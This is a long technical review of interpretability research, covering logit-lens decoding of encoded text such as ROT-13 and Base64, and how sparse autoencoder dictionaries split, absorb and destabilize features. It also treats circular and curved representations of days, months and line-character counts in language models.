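Two studies have looked for plain words inside models that write encoded text. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a model with 70 billion weights to write out its reasoning in ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. They then asked it 50 multi-step questions, such as the capital of the state where a famous person was born. As the model wrote each encoded word, the logit lens often gave the English word, most reliably around layer 58 of 80.

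The training may partly explain this. Fang and Marks made their examples by converting the original model's English reasoning into ROT-13, so the simplest thing for the model to learn may have been to keep reasoning in English and change the letters at the end. They point out that a code that emerged on its own during training might not correspond so neatly to English.

Gross and colleagues applied the logit lens to models without this training. When Llama wrote "water" in Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits ("w4t3r"), the plain word appeared around layers 22 to 24. The model began to break it up at layer 28 and substituted the digits only in the last two layers. Qwen followed the same order. This resembles the pattern for speech and for languages, with shared content in the middle layers and the format near the output.

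Base64 was the exception. When Gemma wrote a word in Base64, the plain word never appeared in the logit lens, and the model produced the first two encoded characters directly. The test used only 15 common words, and "water" by itself always becomes "d2F0ZXI=", so Gemma may have memorised the encodings. It may also have represented the plain word in a form the logit lens can't detect, since the lens finds only what resembles the model's final output. The result comes from one small model and covers only writing Base64, not reading it.

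### Comparing the two versions layer by layer

No one appears to have published a layer-by-layer comparison of the features active for a sentence and for its Base64 version. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) includes Base64 in a pilot that follows one direction through the layers of a Qwen model, but eight prompts are too few to support a general conclusion. The method used for translations would work here with few changes.

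The experiment needs an open model that can answer encoded questions directly, and a dictionary for each layer. A researcher would take a few hundred sentences on different subjects and run each one plain and encoded. Write P for the set of features active anywhere in the plain sentence and E for the set active anywhere in the encoded one. The overlap is

overlap = |P ∩ E| / |P ∪ E|

Suppose 300 features are active for the plain sentence, 400 for the encoded one and 100 for both. The overlap is 100/600, or about 0.17. This number means little by itself because some features are active for almost any input, so the researcher would also compare the plain sentence with the encoded version of an unrelated sentence. If that version also has 400 active features and shares 70 with the plain sentence, the overlap is 70/630, or about 0.11. The difference of about 0.06 is the part that depends on content.

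The comparison needs several controls:

- Both encoded sentences should have the same number of tokens, because more features are active somewhere in a longer input. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, looked for plain-text content in encoded prompts, most of the encodings that seemed to preserve it no longer did once they controlled for length.
- The instructions around the sentence should stay the same. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that changing the text around a prompt altered the set of active features more than small edits to the prompt itself did.
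- The sentences should include unusual ones, which the model can't have memorised in encoded form. Adding one or two spaces at the start before encoding would produce the other two alignments of the same message.

Even perfect decoding would not bring the overlap to 1, because the format features would still differ. In *TokDrift* (2025), reformatting code without changing its meaning usually left a model's middle layers similar, but some spacing changes did not. The overlap between a plain sentence and a plain paraphrase of it would be a more realistic upper limit.

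If the model reuses its content features, the difference between matching and unrelated sentences should be near zero in the early layers and rise once the model has decoded the string. It probably won't rise much before the middle layers, since *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that readable content appears only after roughly the first third of a model's layers, even when the input is a raw protein sequence. If the difference stays near zero in every layer but the model still answers correctly, the model may have separate features for encoded content, or the dictionary may have missed the shared ones.

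The same features could also be active on encoded and plain text without the model using them to answer. A researcher could check this by giving the model the encoded question about Finland, switching off the Finland features found with plain text, and switching on the Norway features. If the model uses the same features for Base64 as for English, its answer should change from Helsinki to Oslo.

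## How the extraction method shapes the features found

Most of the Base64 features found in language models are units of a sparse autoencoder, and their number depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, which the researcher picks. In the one-layer model, the number of Base64 units rose from one to three and then to many as the dictionary grew. Either the larger dictionaries reveal finer divisions that the model makes, or the autoencoder creates some of those divisions itself.

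### Blurred features or composites

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the most fine-grained features are the real ones. On this view, the model has many features that point in similar directions, and a small dictionary merges each group of them into one unit that points roughly towards their average.

A dictionary with too few units has less reconstruction error if it merges similar features than if it leaves out equally common dissimilar ones. Suppose the activations for a lone digit in Base64 and for any other Base64 token both have length one, with a cosine of 0.9 between them. A unit that points in the direction of the other Base64 tokens reconstructs the lone-digit activation with a squared error of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. If the dictionary has no unit for an unrelated feature of the same strength, the squared error is 1 each time that feature appears. A dictionary with more units can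 represent the similar features separately.

In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024), Demian Till argued for the opposite view: the broad features are the real ones, and larger dictionaries combine them because the sparsity penalty makes combinations cheap. Suppose that two features have perpendicular directions a and b of length one, and that they always occur together at strength 1. The activation is then a + b, which has length √2, or 1.41. An autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

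```
one unit for a, one for b    both fire at 1            penalty 1 + 1 = 2
one unit for a + b           fires at 1.41             penalty 1.41
```

When two perpendicular features each fire at 1, a sparse autoencoder can represent them with two separate units or with one composite unit. The composite unit fires at 1.41 because every direction in the dictionary must have length one. Both options rebuild the activation exactly, but the composite lowers the loss by 0.59λ, where λ is the weight on the penalty for total activation. The reduction grows with the number of features combined. For three perpendicular features, the penalty is 3λ with separate units and 1.73λ with one composite unit.

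Even if a and b sometimes occur alone, a third unit for the combination still lowers the sparsity penalty, provided that the encoder switches off the separate units whenever the combined unit fires. A large dictionary has enough units for this. Many newer dictionaries, called TopK dictionaries, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active units for each token. They also favour combined units, because using one unit instead of two leaves room for another active unit.

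Till applied this reasoning to the many features for "the" in different subjects. The model may have one feature for the word "the", one for mathematical prose and one for abstract algebra. A small dictionary would combine the first two, since they often occur together. A larger one would have room for the rarer combination of all three, so the feature for "the" in mathematical prose would appear to split.

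Composites can also displace rare features. Suppose a dictionary has three units, a λ of 0.1 and three features of strength 1, two common and one rare. Using the third unit for a combination of the two common features lowers the loss by about 0.06 each time they occur together. Leaving the rare feature without a unit raises the loss by about 0.9 each time it appears, because the error rises by 1 and the penalty falls by 0.1. The autoencoder therefore has a lower loss without the rare feature if the common features occur together more than about 15 times as often as the rare one appears.

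Similar directions do not distinguish the two explanations. Two composites that share one of their two parts have a cosine of 0.5, so composites form clusters just as blurred features would. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask describe a weekday unit in a dictionary of 768 units that was replaced by separate units for Monday, Tuesday and so on in a dictionary of 49,152. The weekday direction was close to the average of the day directions, as blurring predicts, but this would also be true if each day's direction were a shared weekday part plus a part specific to that day.

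Till proposed adding a term to the autoencoder's loss that penalizes overlap between feature directions. If the model's features are nearly perpendicular, the autoencoder should rebuild activations almost as well with this term as without it. When a reader tried this on a one-layer model, the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828. This was a quick test with one dictionary, and the method relies on real features having little overlap. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features that occurred together sometimes overlapped.

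### General features with holes

A composite feature can also make the general feature it draws on less reliable. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied how Google's Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one dictionary for the model's layer 3, unit 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, but it does not fire on "short". Another unit, 1085, fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

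The model can still spell "short". To find out how, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations to find the direction that represents "starts with S". Unit 1085 points only slightly in that direction, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of unit 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes roughly as much of the S direction as unit 6510 does on other words. The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set individual units to zero. Setting unit 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for S far more than setting any other unit to zero. After they removed the S component from unit 1085's direction, setting the unit to zero no longer had a significant effect.

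The penalty explains the hole in unit 6510. Write s for the direction of "starts with S" and t for the direction of the word "short", and suppose that both have strength 1:

| Dictionary | Penalty on "short" | Penalty on other S words |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for s, one for t | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| One unit for s, one for s + t | 1.41 | 1 |

Both dictionaries have two units and rebuild every activation exactly, but the second has a lower penalty. Its unit for S must not fire on "short", or the autoencoder would count the S direction twice. This arrangement needs no extra unit because "short" always starts with S, whereas a composite of two features that sometimes occur alone would need one. Absorption can therefore lower the penalty even in a dictionary with no spare units.

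Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations built from four known features. When the features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the researchers changed the data so that a specific feature appeared only together with a general one, the unit for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites a more general result by Dorrell, who explained both splitting and absorption using the conditions for a minimum of the penalised loss, without assuming a list of true features.

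Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active units per token. The true rate is probably higher than they measured, because they counted only cases in which the general unit was completely inactive and a single other unit clearly took its place.

"A is for Absorption" also reports ordinary splitting, where one dictionary had a unit for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". This does little harm, since the two units are easy to find and together cover the letter. Absorption is harder to notice. Someone who labels unit 6510 by reading the passages on which it fires will see only words that start with S, and won't learn from them that the unit fails to fire on "short".

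Adjusting the number of active units helps only up to a point. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that a dictionary with too few active units per token mixes features that tend to occur together, and that having too many also mixes features. It finds that most commonly used dictionaries have too few, and offers a way to find the right number. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity would not be enough to remove absorption.

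How often an autoencoder finds the right features depends heavily on the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in which they knew every feature in advance, which nobody does for a real language model. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

If a large enough dictionary contained the model's real features, dictionaries should stop changing in kind as they grow. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such a dictionary. They call units canonical if they form a unique and complete set and can't be broken into smaller parts. Most of their dictionaries describe one layer of GPT-2 Small and have between 768 and 98,304 units.

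Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by moving units into it from a larger dictionary and measuring the reconstruction error. Bussmann and Leask report results for two neighbouring sizes, 768 and 1,536 units. Of the 1,536 units in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match (a cosine above 0.7) in the smaller one. Adding these units one at a time lowered the error in 628 cases, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The other 879 units had a close match, and adding 598 of them raised the error because the stitched dictionary then represented the same thing twice.

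The small dictionary therefore misses things, as both explanations allow. But some units in the larger dictionaries resembled several units in the smaller one, which is harder to explain by blurring. If small units were blurred versions of finer ones, each large-dictionary unit should resemble only one small unit. The overlap with several small units suggests that the larger dictionary combined them.

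Leask and colleagues illustrate this with colours and shapes. A model that represents three colours and three shapes has six features, and a small dictionary might have one unit for each. A larger dictionary could instead have nine units, one for each combination, such as "blue square". It would need only one active unit per object instead of two, but it would have learned nothing new about the model.

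To see whether units have parts, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 units, treating each direction as if it were an activation. The second autoencoder had 2,304 units and represented each direction with about four of them. The unit for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The unit for the Android operating system had parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a unit's parts, a language model picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the units of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

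This is the best evidence for composites, but it does not show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so it left much of what distinguishes one unit from another unexplained. It was also sparse, so its training, like the first autoencoder's, favored describing everything with a few shared pieces. Only some of the parts match how a person might define Einstein, since "German-born" and "physicist" would fit a human definition but the letter E would not.

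Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives the right set of units and advised researchers to choose a size to suit the task. They left open whether canonical units exist.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their starting weights

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Changing the seed doesn't change the language model, so any difference between two dictionaries trained identically except for the seed comes from the extraction method. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK dictionaries with different seeds on the same activations in the same order.

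An algorithm paired each unit in one dictionary with a single unit in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. It was run once on the units' encoder templates and once on their decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 units for Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features, and two of 131,072 units for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the units in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

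Some of the unmatched units respond to patterns that people can understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell with 87% accuracy which passages would activate it. The most similar unit in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. Units that appeared in more dictionaries had better descriptions on average, but any single dictionary misses some features that people could understand.

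In an earlier version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attributed the differences to the many local minima of the loss, which allow training to end in different places. They also found that larger dictionaries differed more from one another. Larger dictionaries should differ less if they were approaching the model's finest features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 units on one layer of GPT-2 and counted, for each unit, how many of the other runs contained a similar one. Most units turned up in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. The table gives the share of units that turned up in at least 95% of the other runs and the share that turned up in at most 5%.

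| Type of dictionary | Active units per token | Variance explained | Units in nearly all runs | Units in almost no other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The unstable units fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and respond mostly to surface details such as punctuation or pieces of words. Removing them barely changes the rebuilt activations or the model's predictions, even when the researchers remove four times as many unstable units as stable ones. Longer training reduced their number at first, but about 8% of the units were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

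The units change from run to run, but together they cover much the same part of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features each had their own direction and another 20 all lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane each time but divided it into different units, and a unit there reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

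Base64 is rare and made of odd fragments, so a dictionary's finer Base64 features are likely to be unstable. Nobody seems to have counted how many reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a different random seed. However, Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries use a penalty on total activity, and dictionaries of that type are the most stable in the table.

*Position* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should prioritize consistency between runs. It measures consistency by the average correlation between matched units and reports 0.80 for TopK dictionaries with suitable design choices. This is compatible with the 30% and 42% figures, since an average can be high while many pairs fall below a cutoff. To improve consistency, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the units of several runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from the units most likely to recur. After brief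 further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary.

Agreement between runs rules out accidents of the starting weights, but the runs may still agree because they share a bias. The penalty that favors composites and holes is the same in every run, and dictionaries that use it agree with one another most. If absorption lowers the loss, it will tend to appear in every run.

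### Nested dictionaries

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss instead. It arranges the autoencoder's units in nested groups. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest group had 2,048 units, the next had 6,144 including those, and so on up to 65,536. The loss adds up a separate reconstruction error for each group, so training pushes the first 2,048 units to reconstruct the activation well on their own.

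This discourages absorption. Suppose the unit for "starts with S" is in the smallest group and the unit for "short" is in a later one. If the general unit doesn't fire on "short", the smallest group's reconstruction loses the S direction, which adds 1 to its error. With λ at 0.1, absorption would reduce the sparsity penalty by only about 0.06.

With about 40 active units per token in both dictionaries, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.49 in the standard dictionary and 0.05 in the nested one. The nested dictionary needed one unit per letter on average instead of three. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary's unit for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once a separate "Lily" unit existed, while in a nested dictionary the general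 unit kept firing alongside the specific one.

Bussmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the faults of larger dictionaries come from the training objective and are not fundamental. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a reliable detector of a broad category. But according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested training does not fully remove the problems.

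A nested autoencoder also brings in an assumption. Its training favors keeping general features whether or not the model uses them, whereas standard training favors replacing them with specific ones. The researcher chooses the group sizes, which influence how general the first units are. Base64 makes up so little of most text that its general unit might not be among the first 2,048, which would leave it less protected against holes.

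### Returning to neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose studying the model's own neurons instead of a dictionary. Their reasons are that dictionaries split and absorb features, and that every dictionary fails to rebuild part of the activation. Using neurons also means the researcher doesn't have to choose a seed or dictionary size after the model is trained.

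Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the correct verb almost as strongly as it did with all of its neurons. They used sentences in which the verb must agree with a singular or plural subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, left the highest-ranked ones unchanged and held the rest at their average activity. Matching this result with dictionary features took about as many units. The finding is evidence against the usual objection that a behaviour involves too many neurons to follow.

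Earlier comparisons favoured dictionaries partly because they used the MLP's output, after the second weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons directly made the necessary set about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with dictionaries. In questions about state capitals, small groups of neurons also carried intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

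These results show that neurons can be a compact way to trace how a model produces one kind of answer, but not that each neuron stands for one category. A neuron that helps choose a plural verb may do something unrelated in other text, just as neuron 470 in the one-layer model fires on both HTML and Base64. Describing that model in terms of neurons would spread Base64 over many of them. Verb agreement is also far more common than Base64, and the test covered no rare formats.

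### One Base64 feature or three

If the smallest dictionary blurs together features that the model keeps separate, then the model itself distinguishes lone digits, encoded text and the rest of Base64. The dictionary's single Base64 unit is then a rough average of these features, and the human concept of Base64 corresponds to a cluster of features instead of a single one. The many Base64 units in the dictionary of 16,384 would be closer still to the model's own categories, which would number more than three.

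Under the composite explanation, the model may have a single Base64 feature that matches the human concept well, plus others that are not specific to Base64, such as one for lone-digit tokens. The digit unit A/1/2364 would then combine the two. With the cosine of 0.9 assumed earlier, the activation on a lone digit is 0.9 of the general Base64 direction plus 0.44 of a perpendicular direction. Representing it with two units would incur a sparsity penalty of 1.34, compared with 1 for a dedicated unit. The category "lone digit in Base64" would then come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

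Absorption would explain why A/1/2357 doesn't fire on single digits. It may be the general Base64 feature with those digits missing, much as unit 6510 is the general S feature without "short". The label "Base64 except single digits" would then be accurate for the unit but misleading about the model. The feature also appears in Bricken and colleagues' second model, but this doesn't rule out absorption, because the researchers extracted it there with the same kind of penalty.

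The distinctions themselves are harder to attribute to the autoencoder, because its encoder is far too simple to decode Base64. Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder partly because a stronger method might recover information that the model itself can't use. If A/1/1544 fires on strings that encode text, the model's activations for those strings must already differ from those for other Base64. Similarly, the lower scores for digits after a lone digit come from the model's own output weights. It remains unclear whether these differences are separate features or variations on one feature.

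One test would be to subtract the general Base64 direction from the digit unit's direction and examine the remainder. If the model's activations also move along the remainder when a lone digit appears in ordinary prose, the digit unit is probably a composite of general Base64 and digit directions. If this happens only inside encoded strings, the model represents digits in Base64 specifically, which supports the blurring explanation.

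Experiments on the one-layer model might not settle whether it uses Base64 as one category or several. Its output scores depend on the sum of the MLP's contributions, so a composite feature has exactly the same effect on them as its separate parts. The model has no later layer that could respond to the general Base64 direction while ignoring the digit part, but a deeper model has such layers. A researcher could add only the shared Base64 direction to the activations of ordinary text and check whether later layers respond as they do to every kind of encoded string. If they do, the model uses Base64 as one category, however many units a dictionary gives it.

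## Concepts represented as circles and curves

A dictionary can divide Base64 coarsely or finely, but each of its units is a single direction that fires or doesn't. A set of such units works like an unordered list, which leaves out the structure of some concepts. Ages and temperatures form a continuum, and the days of the week form a cycle. A dictionary with one unit per day contains the right seven items but doesn't show that Sunday comes just before Monday.

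The arrangement of the directions can encode which days are close together in the week. If the seven days were represented by perpendicular vectors of length one, every pair would be 1.41 apart. If they sat evenly around a circle of radius one, neighbouring days would be 0.87 apart and days three apart would be 1.95 apart. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be furthest apart even though they are neighbouring days.

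### Days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries to search for such shapes. They expected an autoencoder to cover a circle with many units, and neighbouring units to have similar directions. So they grouped units with similar directions in dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most. In both models, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle, and so did the months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the 20th century.

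A circular plot could be a combination of simpler features. The researchers call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A location is reducible in the first way, because it splits into latitude and longitude, and dog breeds are reducible in the second. The researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 units on approximate versions of these tests, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

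Researchers tested whether models use the circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

The researchers then trained a probe, a simple readout of the activations, to find the circle at the word for the starting day or month. They moved the point on the circle to a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the point inside or outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle.

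People can easily recognise this arrangement because they draw clocks and calendars as circles. Text alone may be enough to produce it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them, and prove that this symmetry leads to a circle in simple word-embedding models. The circle still appeared even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months.

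Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds months using ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 into February. They copied the part of the activation that holds the sum in the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made the model answer an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month.

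The sum forms at layer 18, but the circle of months for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, the model represents the sum on several other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The numbers 4 and 14 share a point on the circle with period 10, so a number's position there gives its last digit. Experiments by Engels and colleagues still show that the starting month's position on its circle matters, but the calculation that follows is ordinary decimal addition, which a person might also use.

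### Counting characters in a line

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed line width, with a break wherever the next word would not fit. A reader can see the margin, but a model receives a sequence of tokens that don't indicate how many characters they contain. To predict a line break, it has to work out how many characters are already on the line, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is.

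In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model predicted the breaks reliably by the third line. Ten dictionary features tracked the number of characters since the last break. One fired from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider for larger counts. Two features were active for most counts, so their relative strength indicated the count more precisely than either one alone.

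Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. They explain the shape as a compromise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Placing all the counts along one straight line would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps neighbours distinguishable without needing 150 dimensions or very large activations.

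The curve also makes it easy to compare the character count with the line width, which has a similar curve. The weights of one attention head rotate the two curves so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width, so the head responds most when the line is nearly full. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads give a good estimate of the room left. Near the end of the model, the room left and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

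Removing the six dimensions from an early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count with a different one changed whether the model started a new line before the word "aluminum". The researchers also inserted "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Some of the attention heads that normally attend to the last line break attended to the "@@" instead, and the model stopped predicting the next line break.

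The number of characters so far in a line is a clear concept, although few readers keep count. The researchers did not recognise it from the features' top-activating passages, which all seemed to be vaguely about line breaks. They understood the features only after testing them on text they had wrapped themselves.

A model could also use the character count to find where each group of four characters begins in Base64. Email programs usually wrap encoded attachments at 76 characters and certificate files at 64. Both numbers are multiples of four, so each full line starts a new group, and a model would need to know only its exact position in the line. But probes that read the count from Haiku's early layers were typically off by about five characters, which is accurate enough for choosing where to break a line of prose but too coarse for decoding.

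### How dictionaries break up a curve

Four units spaced 90 degrees apart are enough to rebuild any point on a circle exactly, and the sparsity penalty explains why autoencoders use more. Take a point of length one halfway between two neighbouring units. Both must fire, and their values add up to:

```
 4 units, 90° apart    1 / cos 45°     = 1.41
 8 units, 45° apart    1 / cos 22.5°   = 1.08
24 units, 15° apart    1 / cos 7.5°    = 1.01
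```

The extra units reveal nothing new about the circle, and they could leave fewer units for other features. In one simulation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, a single common feature of this kind took up so many units that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million distinct features. If real dictionaries behaved like this, rare categories such as Base64 would be among those left out.

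Larger autoencoders may not keep dividing a circle into more features. When artificial points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders soon stopped benefiting from extra units. The circles that Engels and colleagues found vary in this way too, because stronger activations lie further out. In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes had features covering very similar ranges of the character count, although some features also split by line width.

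In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ask when a dictionary recovers a whole manifold, meaning a shape such as a curve or surface. Ideally, a small fixed group of units spans the few dimensions the shape occupies, and the same group fires for every point on it. Otherwise, each unit covers one stretch of the shape. They call this shattering if the stretches barely overlap, and dilution if many redundant units fire at once and no small group accounts for the shape.

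They first tested this on artificial data, where they knew the shapes in advance. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a space of 128 dimensions and made each data point by adding up points from four of them. They then trained dictionaries of 512 units, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active. Recovery was best with about four active units. Unrelated shapes shared units when fewer were active, and redundant units covered the same shape when more were active.

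In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues examined the shapes that represent days, years, ages, temperatures, colours and other concepts. They trained dictionaries of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 units, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each shape, they added the most useful units one at a time and measured how much of the shape these units could rebuild. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of units exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied, so no design recovered the shapes compactly. Bhalla and colleagues place current dictionaries in the dilution range.

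In most of the dictionaries, for example, some units fired on years with the same last digit and others encoded the decade. Someone who read the passages for one of the last-digit units might label it "years ending in 7", which would be accurate but wouldn't suggest a timeline. The units differed a good deal from one dictionary to another, as they do between random seeds, but the shapes they traced together were much more alike.

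Bhalla and colleagues also tried to reassemble the shapes without knowing them in advance. Grouping units by similar directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the units for colours, days and temperatures, which may partly explain why the earlier search found so few shapes. Grouping them by which units fire together, or tend not to, worked much better. It also revealed a shape nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of imprecision in scientific writing. The researchers regard the method as a workaround, since many units respond to several things and blur the groups.

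### One curve or many features

Circles and curves are compatible with the view that features are directions. In a 2024 note published by Anthropic, Chris Olah observes that every point on such a shape defines a direction, and that moving outwards along that direction makes the same property more intense. A circle of days is therefore equivalent to infinitely many ordinary features, one for each angle, and a classifier for "Tuesday" works equally well under either description.

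*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that if features are single directions, we should be able to rebuild any curved shape from them. It tests this on a collection of 865 named colours, which a model received as numerical colour codes. The shape can be rebuilt from the firing strengths of eight dictionary units, without using the units' directions. The eight were chosen from the 16 units most common in the collection, so it is unclear how well an arbitrary choice would do.

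A curved pattern can also mean that researchers are looking for the wrong concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers applied to its activations could predict whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the classifiers instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. The model had a simple direction for "mine or yours", whereas a spectator would think of the pieces as black or white.

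Olah suggests continuity as evidence for a single shape. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle has meaningful points between the named days. Engels and colleagues found roughly this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" and "very late" moved a day's representation towards the previous or next day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for the mean of a bell-shaped distribution. The researchers trained probes for particular values of the mean and obtained probes for intermediate values by interpolation, which would not work if the probes were unrelated classifiers.

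A continuous representation could still be a list of separate features, since "late on Tuesday" could be a strong Tuesday feature plus a weak Wednesday one. Interventions are more informative. If the days are separate features, the obvious way to change an activation gradually from Monday to Thursday is to turn Monday down and Thursday up, which moves the activation in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared this with moving along the curve in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. Over four tasks, outputs along the curve stayed about 2.8 times closer to those the model produces without intervention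 than outputs along the straight line did.

The researchers drew the curve through the average activation for each day, so it was bound to pass near Tuesday. They therefore also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the output change naturally from one day to the next. The paths they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, though less closely for ages than for days. The experiment was at layer 28 of 32, after the addition that Feucht and colleagues describe, so it is evidence for a circle in how the model prepares its answer, but not in how it calculates that answer.

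Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions of the character count as equally true. Ten features and their interactions can explain what the attention heads do, but one curve and one rotation explain it more simply. The researchers call the extra complexity of the feature description a "complexity tax". They could find the curve only because they knew which quantity to plot, and nobody knows the right quantity for most features.

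A list of separate features can represent the lone digits in Base64 without losing information, because no token is halfway between a digit and a letter. But position within a group of four characters is cyclic, since the first position follows the fourth. If a model tracks this position on a circle, a dictionary might split the circle into four features, one for each position at which a token can end. Someone reading the passages that activate any one of these features would see only random-looking strings.

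## How to test whether a feature matches a concept

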